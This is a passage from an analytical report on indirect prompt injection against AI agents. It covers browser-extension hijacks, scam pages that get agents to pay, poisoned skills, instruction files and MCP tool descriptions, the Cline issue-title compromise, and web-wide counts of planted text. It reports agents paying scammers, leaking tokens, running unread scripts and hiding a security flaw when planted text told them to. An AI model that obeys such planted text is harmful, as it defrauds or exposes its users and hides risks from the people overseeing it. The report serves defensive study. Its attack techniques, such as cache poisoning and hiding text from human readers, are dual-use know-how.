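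*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July, with targets that included Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. In August, *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину?* ("Did you trust an AI agent with your daily routine?"; Antipov, 2026) reported that a hidden command in Hebrew had bypassed the protections of Atlas and other AI browsers. These reports show that several companies' products were vulnerable in mid-2026, but not how often attacks on ordinary users' agents would succeed, because researchers look for an attack that works and publish it when they find one.

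An attack disclosed in September 2026, which the security researcher Gal Weizman called BragJack, used a malicious browser extension instead. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports that a single extension could take over AI features in Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude's browser extension. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, explains that the malicious extension intercepted browser traffic and gave the assistant a complete set of instructions. Depending on the product, the extension could then read local files, use the camera or microphone, or have the assistant summarise the user's emails and send the results elsewhere. Google and Microsoft issued patches, and vendors paid Weizman more than $20,000 in rewards.

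BragJack falls outside the usual meaning of indirect prompt injection because a web page alone could not carry it out. The attacker must first get an extension into the victim's browser. The attack still matters for the exposure of browser agents. Browsers limit what an extension may do, but an AI assistant in the same browser may have much wider privileges, which the extension could use. A model that ignored all instructions on web pages would not prevent this, because the false instructions arrived through a channel the model was supposed to trust.

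### Pages that ask an agent to pay

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two scams that criminals put on the live web, unlike the attacks on Copilot, Agentforce and Gemini, which researchers built. Zscaler, the security company that found the scams, tested 26 models on them.

The first page posed as documentation for a Python software library. It contained keywords intended to make it rank high when developers or their agents searched for help with installation errors. Hidden text and machine-readable product data presented a three-dollar developer licence as the solution. The page offered payment by card or cryptocurrency and then produced a fake licence key. Zscaler also found ten repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub that linked to similar pages.

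For the test, Zscaler gave an agent tools for browsing and paying, told it to work independently and set no spending limit. No real money was at stake. The agent made the scam payment when it ran on Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not when it ran on any of the other 22 models. Zscaler chose the settings to show the greatest possible exposure, so an agent that had to ask before each purchase should do better.

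The scam combined instruction injection with a false claim about what the task required. Developers sometimes need to buy a licence, and three dollars is a plausible price. Human visitors could see the payment options, so the attacker evidently hoped to fool people as well. An agent that had learned to ignore hidden commands could still pay because it believed the page. To avoid the scam, it would have to check whether the library and the error were real.

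The second page imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden instructions for models to treat the fake address as official and rank it first. Zscaler took away the payment tool and asked each model which addresses it trusted. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when it was shown with other sources that did not include the real DeBank site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source shown. When Zscaler supplied the official site for comparison, no model chose the fake.

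Two errors across 26 models are too few to rank GPT-5.4 below the rest, especially since Zscaler doesn't report how many times it ran each model. The effect of the comparison is more useful because it suggests a defence. A bank or cryptocurrency service could publish its official address in a register, and agents could check a site against it instead of judging how trustworthy the page sounds. This would protect against impersonation, but not against the fake library, which had no genuine version to compare it with.

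People are still more cautious about giving agents access to their money than to their email. In a 2026 Menlo survey quoted by TechRadar, 36 per cent of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20 per cent to their financial accounts. For now, an attacker who targets many agents will more often find ones with access to email than ones with access to financial accounts.

### Assistants that make the first suggestion

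Most of these attacks take effect only after the user asks a question or sets a task. A *proactive* assistant uses notes, messages and other context to decide when to offer help, so it may read planted text and act on it when the user has not asked for anything.

Wang and colleagues ran their product-recommendation tests, described earlier, in PARE, TGL and ProPerSim, three environments built for such assistants. The planted text gave the agent up to three tasks: promote the option, connect it to what the agent knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps. They tested different combinations of these tasks, with GPT-5 as both the agent and the user. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the user authorised the option.

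| What the planted text asked for | PARE | TGL | ProPerSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (neutral text) | 11.8 | 23.6 | 27.1 |
| Promotion | 43.8 | 34.7 | 45.8 |
| Promotion and offers of help | 34.0 | 25.7 | 45.1 |
| Promotion and a personal reason | 79.9 | 51.4 | 50.7 |
| All three | 88.2 | 56.9 | 55.6 |

Personal reasons had the largest added effect in the first two environments. In ProPerSim they added less, probably because its memory system already gave the agent relevant facts about the user. Offers of help increased acceptance only when the recommendation also included a personal reason.

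A smaller test separated the effect of personal relevance from that of length. Simulated users saw 43 recommendations in several versions. They accepted 55.8 per cent of the versions that only promoted the option, which averaged 446 words. Expanding these to 970 words raised acceptance to just 60.5 per cent. Users accepted 90.7 per cent of the versions that gave a correct personal reason, though these averaged only 338 words. They rejected every version that described the wrong configuration for their needs.

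Controls that stop private data from leaving a system would miss this attack, because the agent uses the user's personal information only in a conversation with that user.

In a further experiment, the attacker's goal was to get the user to do something, such as attend an event or take on an unpaid responsibility. The user could object, and the conversation could run for five exchanges. The agent materially supported the goal at least once in 92 per cent of conversations with planted text, compared with 32 per cent without it. The share in which the user fully agreed rose from 8 to 24 per cent. With only 25 tasks, that is an increase from two agreements to six, so the evidence that planted text changed the agent's behaviour is stronger than the evidence that it changed the user's decision.

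These experiments do not show how much danger comes from proactivity itself, because Wang and colleagues did not compare their agents with similar ones that spoke only when asked. The agents also offered future help without carrying it out. An assistant that could also book the event or accept the responsibility would give the user less chance to object.

### How many victims are documented?

None of these attacks on office, calendar, browser and payment agents has a documented victim. Microsoft reported no known exploitation of EchoLeak against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* says that ShadowLeak was not evidence of a public campaign with victims. Reports on ForcedLeak describe what an attacker could have stolen. Nassi and colleagues attacked only their own accounts, and the browser attacks were researchers' demonstrations.

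The wording of some reports can obscure this. The subtitle of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but "real-world" here means that it worked on a commercial product. Zscaler says its tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact", although its agent spent no real money.

The two scams Zscaler reported differ from the other cases because real attackers put them online, but nobody has identified an agent that paid. The cryptocurrency wallet on the fake documentation page had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler thinks the attacker may have used it in earlier scams. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, attributes "financial losses" to the campaigns in a summary labelled as AI-generated. Zscaler's post documents no such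 losses.

A count of zero is stronger evidence about fraudulent payments than about stolen data. A payment, even one of only three dollars, appears on a card statement or a public cryptocurrency ledger, where the owner may notice it. A victim of EchoLeak would have seen a broken image, and the data would have left through a Microsoft service. For ShadowLeak, the most useful records would have been on OpenAI's servers. Customers therefore depend largely on the makers of the vulnerable assistants to discover whether anyone used these attacks against them.

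## How does outside text reach coding agents and security tools?

Unlike the attacks on office and browser agents, an attack on a coding project has documented victims. In February 2026, an intrusion that probably began with the title of a bug report led to unwanted software being installed on the computers of people who use the coding tool Cline.

A coding agent is a model that reads and edits program code and runs commands. Some coding agents run on a developer's computer, which also holds private files and login keys. Others run in a *build pipeline*, the automated steps that test a program and release it to users. On GitHub, a pipeline consists of *workflows*, which can start automatically when somebody posts a message. A workflow usually has a token, a temporary password for reading or changing the project. An attacker who hijacks the agent may be able to steal keys or alter the program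 for everyone who installs it.

### What a coding agent reads

| Text | Who can write it | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Issues (bug reports and requests) and comments | On most public projects, anyone with an account | When it sorts or answers them |
| Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) | The same people | When it reviews the proposal |
| Project instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md | The maintainers, or anyone whose pull request adds one | When it starts work |
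| Documentation and metadata of other people's packages | Each package's authors | When it looks for a package or an installation fix |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the tool's server | When it connects to the server |
| Skill files, which are downloadable instructions for a type of task | The skill's author | When it decides that the skill fits the task |

The attack that used a fake documentation page to request a payment from agents relied on them looking up installation errors. Such pages, like issues and pull requests, are material for the agent to assess, so developers can at least train a model to ignore commands in them. Instruction files, tool descriptions and skills, however, are meant to guide the agent, and they would be useless if the model ignored every instruction in them.

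### From an issue title to an unwanted program

Cline is an open-source coding agent with a claimed five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read and responded to each new issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the workflow, which allowed Claude to run commands.

The security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* that the workflow copied the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt. He tested this on a copy of the project, using a title that looked like an error message and told Claude to install a helper package. Claude Opus 4.5 installed it in every attempt, though Khan does not say how many he made. Installing a package can run a script that its author attached, so Claude had no chance to inspect the code first. The same model resisted demands for full marks in student papers, but it followed this instruction,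 which was a plausible technical step.

The workflow could read the project on GitHub and write to issues, but it could not change the code or publish a release. Khan found a way around these limits through the cache, a store of files that a project's workflows share to save time. An attacker's code could fill the cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk, which makes GitHub delete older entries. The code could then save altered files under the names that Cline's nightly release workflow looks up. That workflow would load and run them while it had access to the keys for publishing Cline.

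Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried repeatedly to reach Cline. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), the company then tried to replace its publishing keys but deleted the wrong one for npm, a registry from which developers install packages. The next day, someone told Khan in an anonymous email that they had working keys. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked all the old keys. On 17 February, someone used the npm key that Cline had failed to delete to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

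The new version differed from the previous one only in its version number and a script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users had not asked for. It stayed current for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes a grith.ai blog that puts downloads at about 4,000. The headline counts each download as a machine, but one machine can download a package several times, as automated build systems routinely do, so the number of people affected is unknown and probably smaller.

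Rizwan describes the effect on users as low and says nobody took their data. But no control at Cline prevented the attacker from using the same key to publish malware, and users avoided worse harm because the attacker chose not to.

The evidence that planted text started this attack is good but incomplete. Neither Khan nor Rizwan identifies the issue the attacker posted. Khan found that several nightly release runs between 31 January and 3 February had failed in a way typical of his own cache-poisoning tool. He calls the issue workflow "the most obvious path" into the cache but says the attacker's first step is unclear. The newsletter *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* gives a more definite account, in which a bug hunter found Khan's test before Khan published it, used the prompt injection to steal the keys and enabled the release of the altered package.

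The maintainers could have known about the danger, because the security company Aikido had described the same kind of flaw on 4 December 2025, 17 days before Cline added the workflow. Rizwan writes that giving a model command access in such a setting is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". The permission looked harmless in one workflow but became dangerous because another workflow trusted the same cache.

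### How many projects are open to strangers?

Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (*GitInject*, 2026) searched GitHub in September 2026 and found roughly 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's coding agent, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's and 1,600 that mention Google's. The search counted files rather than projects, and many of the workflows may run only for trusted staff.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) made a smaller but more careful count in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*. They collected 13,392 workflows that call a model, from 10,792 repositories (projects' stores of code). Their software searched for workflows in which text that an outsider can write reaches the model without an effective check on who wrote it, and could then affect what the workflow does. It flagged 519, and the team's manual review confirmed that 496 were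 exploitable. These came from 440 repositories, about 4 per cent of those examined.

In 393 of the 496 cases, the workflow used GitHub's ai-inference component instead of a coding agent. This component sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer as text. An ordinary script then used the answer, for example to label an issue or post a comment. The script acts on whatever the model writes, a risk that a maintainer may miss because the model has no tools.

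About half of the 795 workflows that used ai-inference were exploitable, compared with 13 of the 5,212 that used Anthropic's main component. The most likely reason for the difference is access control. Anthropic's component has a setting that controls whether people without write access to the project can start the agent, and Cline had set it to let anyone do so. The ai-inference component has no such setting, so each maintainer has to add a check. Only 21 of the 1,033 AI components that Wang, Hou and colleagues examined offered any control over who could start them.

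"Exploitable" here means that an attacker's text can reach the model and that the model's output can affect something. The researchers did not attack live projects, so they did not measure how often the models would follow an attacker's instructions. A wrong label on a bug report is a nuisance, but 307 of the confirmed cases involved running commands or tools, which is more serious. The 4 per cent figure is probably an undercount for the workflows they collected, because the team checked 400 warnings that other scanners had raised and theirs had not, and found that 13 were real.

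The companies that build the agents made similar mistakes. OpenAI's repository for its coding agent, Codex, had a vulnerable workflow for labelling issues, and so did an official example Google gave users of its agent. Smaller projects were often hard to warn, because 102 of the 187 previously unknown cases the team prioritized were in repositories with no private way to report a security flaw.

### When a stranger's file becomes the agent's instructions

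Cline's workflow passed a stranger's words to Claude as part of an issue. Isbarov and colleagues studied instruction files for coding agents, where such words carry more authority. Many projects contain one of these files, which might explain how to run the tests or which style to follow. The agent loads the file before starting work and treats it as guidance from the project's owners.

When an agent reviews a pull request, the workflow usually copies the proposed version of the project onto a temporary machine. If the pull request adds or changes the agent's instruction file, the agent loads that version even though no maintainer has accepted it, so a stranger can write the instructions for the agent reviewing their code.

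Isbarov and colleagues tested this in real GitHub workflows on temporary repositories. One attack was meant to make the agent publish a secret token in a review comment, and another was meant to make it overlook a security flaw. The table shows how many of the attacks worked when the planted text was in a pull request or issue, and how many worked when it was in an instruction file.

| Model | Pull request or issue | Instruction file |
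|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Four models resisted every attack in pull requests and issues but followed those in both instruction files. For these models, where the software put the text mattered more than the instructions it contained. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted attacks through both routes, which suggests that better models can help even when the surrounding software gives a stranger's file too much authority.

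A model may still be vulnerable even if no attack succeeded in the tests. The researchers ran each attack five times, and five failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43 per cent. They also tested only particular attacks, while Khan needed just one title that suited Cline's workflow.

The instruction-file attacks also worked on Claude in all five runs on GitLab and Hugging Face, two other platforms for sharing code or models. Putting a request for the token in the pull request's description also worked in all five runs on Hugging Face, but never on GitHub or GitLab. The researchers suspect that Hugging Face's agent gives the description the same authority as an instruction file, but they did not confirm this.

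Isbarov and colleagues also compared their results from real workflows with three established test suites that simulate an agent's tools. Of 14 attacks that worked on GitHub, AgentDojo recorded ten as failures, and the other two suites, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, missed all 14. In some of these attacks, the agent looked for a token that GitHub's software had stored in a settings file. The simulated machine had no such file, so an agent that obeyed the attacker found nothing and the suite recorded a failure. AgentDojo also counted as successes eight attacks that GitHub's own restrictions would have stopped. A simulation can therefore overstate or understate how often attacks succeed in a real build pipeline.

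### Skills

A skill is a folder with a file of instructions, and sometimes scripts, for a task such as making presentations or handling payments. The agent sees a short description of each installed skill when it starts, and opens the full file when it decides the skill is relevant. Users can write their own skills, but many download them from public collections, and few check every line.

In *SKILL-INJECT*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) added malicious instructions to 23 skills and tested them in coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Thirty of the instructions were plainly harmful, such as an instruction to encrypt the user's documents and delete the originals, presented as a security procedure. Another 41 were harmful only in some circumstances. For example, an instruction in a presentation skill was to upload a backup of each file to an outside server, which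 would be reasonable if the user's company ran that server. The researchers paired the instructions with ordinary tasks to make 202 test cases.

The table shows how often agents carried out the plainly harmful instructions. The last column gives the share of these instructions that worked at least once in five attempts, each with a different skill, position or task. That column covers a smaller set of instructions and relies on a different judging model, so small differences between it and the other columns mean little.

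| Model | One attempt | At least once in five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 19.4% |

Larger models were not always safer. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, did best on a single attempt. The coding version of GPT-5.2 did much worse than the general version.

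The success rate of up to 80 per cent in the paper's abstract needs careful interpretation. Gemini 3 Flash carried out 79 per cent of the instructions that depended on circumstances, in tests where nobody had told it whether the action was allowed. Schmotz and colleagues call that situation ambiguous. An agent that follows a backup instruction in a skill its user chose to install has not clearly done anything wrong.

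They therefore repeated these tests with a policy that either forbade or approved the action. On average across three models, agents carried out 46.8 per cent of the instructions with no policy and 26.1 per cent when a policy forbade them. When the attacker also added a sentence to the skill's short description, the rate under the forbidding policy rose to 43.7 per cent, nearly cancelling the policy's effect. The agent reads the description when it starts, so it may already treat the action as part of the skill's normal work.

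When the policy explicitly allowed the instructions, the agents carried out 43.1 per cent of them on average, slightly fewer than with no policy. Refusing was an error in these cases. The agents were not reliably checking the action against the policy, as they would need to do to tell a real backup from a theft.

Attackers can also put the harmful step in a script and have the skill refer to it. In the paper's table, this raised the success rate from 53.7 to 62.8 per cent for plainly harmful actions and from 53.8 to 71.8 per cent for the others. The paper's text, however, gives an average gain of more than 30 points. Agents often ran the script without reading it.

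These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the difficulty that Schmotz and colleagues describe will remain, because many defences work by detecting instructions in places that should contain only data. A skill consists of instructions, so such a defence would flag all or none of it.

### Tool descriptions

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard introduced in late 2024 for connecting agents to outside tools. A tool's provider runs a server, which describes to the agent what each tool does and what information it needs. The model reads these descriptions to decide which tool to use, so the provider can influence the agent through ordinary sentences.

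In tool poisoning, the provider puts a command in the tool's description. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) includes an attack in which the provider claims that the agent must read private files before the tool will work. The provider can also put the command in the notes about a single input field, or write it in characters that a person cannot see. Chu points out that an agent cannot tell the malicious server from a legitimate provider.

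Checking a server once offers limited protection because MCP has no way to lock a tool's description to the version that somebody approved (*MCPThreatHive*, 2026). A provider could offer an honest tool, wait until people rely on it, and then change the description without touching the software on users' computers.

One early measurement found little of this in practice. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) used a detection tool to search mcp.so, a public registry of servers, and identified six descriptions containing suspicious instructions. Four were demonstrations of the technique, and two could confuse a model about which tool to use. One description told the model to finish its task and then call another tool, which marks an email as handled. That could be careless programming rather than an attack.

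The same study identified 377 servers on the registry with vulnerable code. The researchers checked 41 by hand and confirmed 37. In late 2025, ordinary programming mistakes were therefore much more common on this registry than planted descriptions. But a one-time search would miss descriptions that providers change later, as well as servers shared elsewhere.

### Security tools that read the attacker's own work

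Models also help security teams sort alerts, read logs and explain suspicious programs. Attackers wrote all the malware that reaches an analyst, whereas most people who send a company a résumé or an email are honest. An attacker can put text for a model in a program's comments, in its file names or in parts that the program never uses. Outsiders can also add text to logs without breaking in, because a server may record the username typed in a failed login or the web address that a visitor requested. The analyst's model can't ignore this text because it is part of the evidence.

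An attacker gains most if the model judges the file or alert harmless, because then nobody may look at it again. An attacker could also hide malware by making the model refuse to analyze it, using text that triggers the model's safety filters, like the text Unit 42 found on web pages. This could work if the security tool treated an unfinished report as a clean one.

In their second attack on coding agents, Isbarov and colleagues used a pull request that added code to protect a website from forged requests, but the code compared secret tokens in a way that could leak information about them. They wrote in the instruction file that a separate security team reviewed such comparisons and that the agent should not report them. Claude had reported the flaw when reviewing the code without the file, but with the file present it wrote that the code handled the comparisons appropriately.

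The planted text worked on seven of the nine models. Similar text in the pull request's description still worked on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. The planted text relied on a believable lie about who was responsible for what. The agent did not run a command or send any data. The harm was that it failed to give a warning, so restricting its tools would not have helped.

The models that Schmotz and colleagues asked to vet skills before installation did better. They recommended between 88 and 99 per cent of the clean skills and rejected most of the malicious ones. Most of the models also rejected skills whose unusual instructions a policy had approved, so their errors were often on the side of caution. However, the planted text was written for the agent that would later use the skill. An attacker who knew a model would vet the file could add text meant to reassure that model.

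Attackers have started to automate this work too. Datadog, a software monitoring company that uses models to help find malicious contributions, receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week from its own staff and outsiders. In late February and early March 2026, it found malicious issues and pull requests in two of its public repositories. They came from hackerbot-claw, an AI agent designed to attack GitHub workflows, including those that use models. Datadog says its existing controls worked, though it has an interest in saying so. An automated attacker can try the same trick on many projects with little effort, and it needs only one with a workflow like Cline's.

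The results for code review and skills may not carry over to malware or logs. An ordinary program has little reason to assure its reader that it is safe, so a passage that does so is a sign of bad intent, and a malware analysis tool could flag it. Models that review code lack this advantage because text addressed to AI is normal in a shared coding project, and a malicious instruction file can look much like the one the maintainers wrote.

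## How much text aimed at models is already on the web?

The attack on Cline and the payment scams that Zscaler found show that people outside laboratories write text for models to obey, but they don't show how common such text is. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web pages for it and confirmed commands aimed at models on 9,676 of them, or about 8 in every million.

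### How the researchers counted

The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and made up about half of its October 2025 snapshot. The team collected phrases from known attacks, such as demands to ignore earlier instructions, and swapped in synonyms to produce 3,963 search terms. These matched 27,860 passages, but more than half were false positives, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Two people reviewed the matches, grouping similar ones to save time, and kept the 12,075 that served as instructions to a model.

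Khodayari and colleagues confirmed another 3,312 instances through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387. Because they found these instances through targeted searches for the same phrases, they used them to describe planted text but not to estimate how common it is.

Far fewer people are responsible than the number of pages suggests. The instances fall into 363 templates, or groups of near-identical wording, and 54 of these templates account for 95 per cent of the instances. Five of the ten most common templates each appear on hundreds of pages or more, but on only one or two hosts (a host is roughly one website). Another template appears on 1,018 hosts, about half the hosts in the combined data, with almost exactly one page on each. This looks like the work of one operator or one piece of shared software, though the paper doesn't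 identify a source. In Common Crawl, 285 of the 24.8 million hosts had planted commands, or about 11 per million.

### Who wrote the text, and why?

Website operators wrote 80.6 per cent of the instances in Common Crawl. People who posted material such as job adverts or marketplace listings on somebody else's site wrote 17.6 per cent. Users leaving comments or forum posts wrote 1.8 per cent, on 127 pages.

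The researchers also labelled each instance in the combined data by its apparent purpose. Some have several labels, so the rows add up to more than 15,387.

| What the planted text tries to do | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model malfunction or produce useless output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop the model reusing content or personal information | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make a bot reveal itself | 3,096 | 245 |
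| Replace the model's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a page, product or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets | 13 | 10 |

The most common template is a request for random numbers, and one page contains a request for the word "cabbage" five million times. The paper classes such disruption as offensive and the next two purposes in the table as defensive, but the categories overlap in practice. At least 1,600 hosts contain both disruptive text and text meant to protect content, and one example of the protective text is a demand for random numbers followed by a claim that anyone who trains on the site gives up their own intellectual property. Much of the "offensive" text probably comes from site owners annoyed that AI companies copy their work.

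Some employers hide instructions in job adverts so that an applicant's AI tool will insert a telltale phrase, much as ICML did with its reviewers. Text that promotes a job candidate was much rarer, with 48 instances. Most résumés are not on the public web, so this count doesn't conflict with the résumé study.

About 70 per cent of the planted text was outside the part of the page that a browser displays. Just over half of all instances were in HTTP headers, technical lines that a server sends before the page. A crawler that saves everything will collect them, but an assistant that receives only the page does not receive them, so they pose no risk to it. Of the 4,608 instances in ordinary page elements, only 236 were visible to a human visitor in January 2026.

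### Would a model follow it?

Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages, each containing a different planted prompt. They supplied every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and checked each answer by hand. The models followed the planted text in 81 runs, or 1.6 per cent.

| What the model received | Followed the planted text | Failed to produce a usable answer |
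|---|---|---|
| Plain text extracted from the page | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| A snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The server's full response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The rate of up to 8 per cent in the paper's abstract applies only to the three smallest models when they received plain text. For the other groups of models, the plain-text rate was between 2.4 and 3.4 per cent. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, followed the planted text in 5 of their 800 runs across all formats.

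Khodayari and colleagues think that HTML helps because it shows the model the markup that hides a passage, whereas in plain text the passage looks like any other sentence. They warn that some of the apparent resistance comes from models failing on long inputs. But leaving out the failed runs would raise the rate for HTML only to about 1.4 per cent, so failures explain little of the difference.

Some models may never have received the planted text, and this is harder to rule out. Extracting plain text normally discards headers, code comments and metadata, and a snapshot may omit anything a visitor cannot see. The paper does not report how many of the 100 prompts survived each conversion. If conversion to plain text removed many of them, models followed the remaining prompts more than 3.9 per cent of the time.

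The closed models pointed out the planted text in 25 per cent of runs, compared with about 5 per cent for the smallest models. In the Wharton grading trials, models that resisted planted commands almost never mentioned them, perhaps because it is more natural to mention odd text in a summary than in a grade. In six runs, a model identified the injection but still obeyed it, for example by switching to German.

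These low rates measure how well the text now on the web works, so they are weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could achieve. Most of that text consists of stock phrases, and Ye and colleagues also found that familiar commands mostly failed. The trials also gave the models no tools, so they did not test whether planted text could make an agent act.

### Is there more of it than before?

In April 2026, Google published a scan of several Common Crawl snapshots, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. It searched for familiar phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent behind each match, and had people check the results. Malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026.

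Google's post gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots, and a snapshot of 3 billion pages is 50% larger than one of 2 billion. A single site could also distort the result, since one operator can put the same text on hundreds of pages. The increase may be real, but the published figures are weak evidence for it.

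Most of what Google found was mild: pranks, requests to add context to a summary, attempts to promote a business, and a link to a page that never finishes loading, which stalls AI systems that open it. A few pages tried to steal data or delete files, but Google thought most of the people who wrote them were experimenting or joking. It did not see significant use of the data-theft methods researchers had published in 2025. It still expects attacks to become more common and sophisticated, because agents can now do more and attackers can automate their work.

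Khodayari and colleagues took pages that contained planted text in October 2025 and looked for older copies in the Internet Archive. The text was already present in 93 per cent of the copies from three months earlier and 66 per cent of those from a year earlier, and they conclude that it is highly durable. However, their sample excludes pages that had already lost the text by October 2025. When they visited the live pages in January 2026, about a third of the instances in ordinary page elements were gone, for example because a listing had expired. The archive figures therefore overstate how long planted text lasts and do not show how fast it is spreading.

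Traps for agents are rare on the open web, at 8 pages per million. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with them, but neither scan gives a reliable rate of growth.

### What security vendors report

Unit 42, Forcepoint and Proofpoint have also published real examples, but none of their reports gives the number of pages or messages examined. Forcepoint, Proofpoint and Unit 42's parent company all sell protection against such attacks.

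Unit 42 ranks attacks by the attacker's goal. It rates nonsense output as low severity, biased hiring decisions or reviews as medium, scams and forced payments as high, and destroying data, leaking secrets and crashing systems as critical. It also lists 22 techniques for hiding planted text or getting it past a model's safeguards, such as inserting invisible characters, splitting a command across several parts of a page and repeating it in several languages. The page from the ad-review case contained 24 attempts. Most attackers used simpler methods, and social engineering, such as a false claim of authority, made up 85 per cent of the methods for getting past safeguards.

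These ratings depend only on the harm that would follow if a model obeyed, regardless of how likely that is. A hidden line telling a scraper to delete its database is therefore rated critical, even if hardly any scraper could do it.

Unit 42's sample differs greatly from that of Khodayari and colleagues. Attempts to destroy data make up 14 per cent of it, while commands meant to damage a system make up about 1 per cent of theirs. In Unit 42's data, 38 per cent of planted text was plainly visible, compared with less than 2 per cent in theirs. Unit 42 used its own monitoring data, which may contain more suspicious sites than an ordinary web archive. Without a total, readers also cannot tell whether a few pages with many attempts dominate the percentages.

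*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani) describes prompt injections that Forcepoint found on live sites. The most alarming is an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal, on a site that is also on Unit 42's list. Others are meant to obtain a secret key or delete files. Several look more like jokes or protests, such as a request for a poem about corn on one site and an instruction to add the word "cows" to summaries on another. On a third site, the planted text is labeled "AI funnies", which Sewani interprets as cover in case somebody inspects the code, though the label may be accurate.

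Sewani says that hidden text telling a model to direct users to the site containing it is among the most widely deployed techniques. Khodayari and colleagues found a template with very similar wording 1,262 times, but every instance was on the same host. Sewani also takes shared wording across sites as a sign of organised tools. The same wording could equally come from people copying a joke or a protest, and Khodayari and colleagues say their data do not show coordination.

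In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reported better evidence of criminal interest. Sellers on closed forums offered tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing planted text, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. One invitation told an assistant to upload financial data and then delete the instruction. Another tool put its text in the image description of an online advertisement.

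An advertised tool may not work. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would read the command in one of the PDFs, because of where the seller put it. Proofpoint had not seen criminals use the email technique regularly or at scale, and it suspects they have little reason to change methods while tricking people still works.

### What a keyword search misses

Three of the four products Proofpoint describes create emails, attachments or invitations, which a scan of the public web won't find. Common Crawl also skips sites that require a login or block crawlers, including most major social media. Google knows of planted text on social media and has announced a separate study of it. Until someone counts that text, the low share that Khodayari and colleagues attribute to users' posts is weak evidence about platforms where users write nearly everything.

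A site can also show planted text only to AI agents and send a clean page to an ordinary crawler. Other people add the text with a script after the page loads, write it in another language, or put it in a picture. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound.

The largest category these scans miss may be planted text that contains no command. More than 90 per cent of the planted passages in the résumé study were data injection, mostly lists of skills, and a search for attack phrases would have missed nearly all of them. It would also miss a fake restaurant recommendation or an invented expert endorsement. The mix on websites is unknown, but if it matched the mix in résumés, these scans would be finding less than a tenth of the planted text.

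Khodayari and colleagues' method also limits what they can conclude about style. Most of their search terms came from attacks that tell a model to drop its instructions, so they were bound to find mainly that kind. They report that 99 per cent of their instances try to override the model's task and that subtle persuasion is rare. A defence built around their 54 templates would stop today's crude text but miss the subtler kind.

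### Why are résumés so different from web pages?

About 1 in 100 résumés contained planted text, roughly 1,200 times the rate for web pages. Most of that gap arises because the résumé figure includes planted text that isn't an instruction. Only about 1 in 1,400 résumés contained an instruction, around 90 times the web rate.

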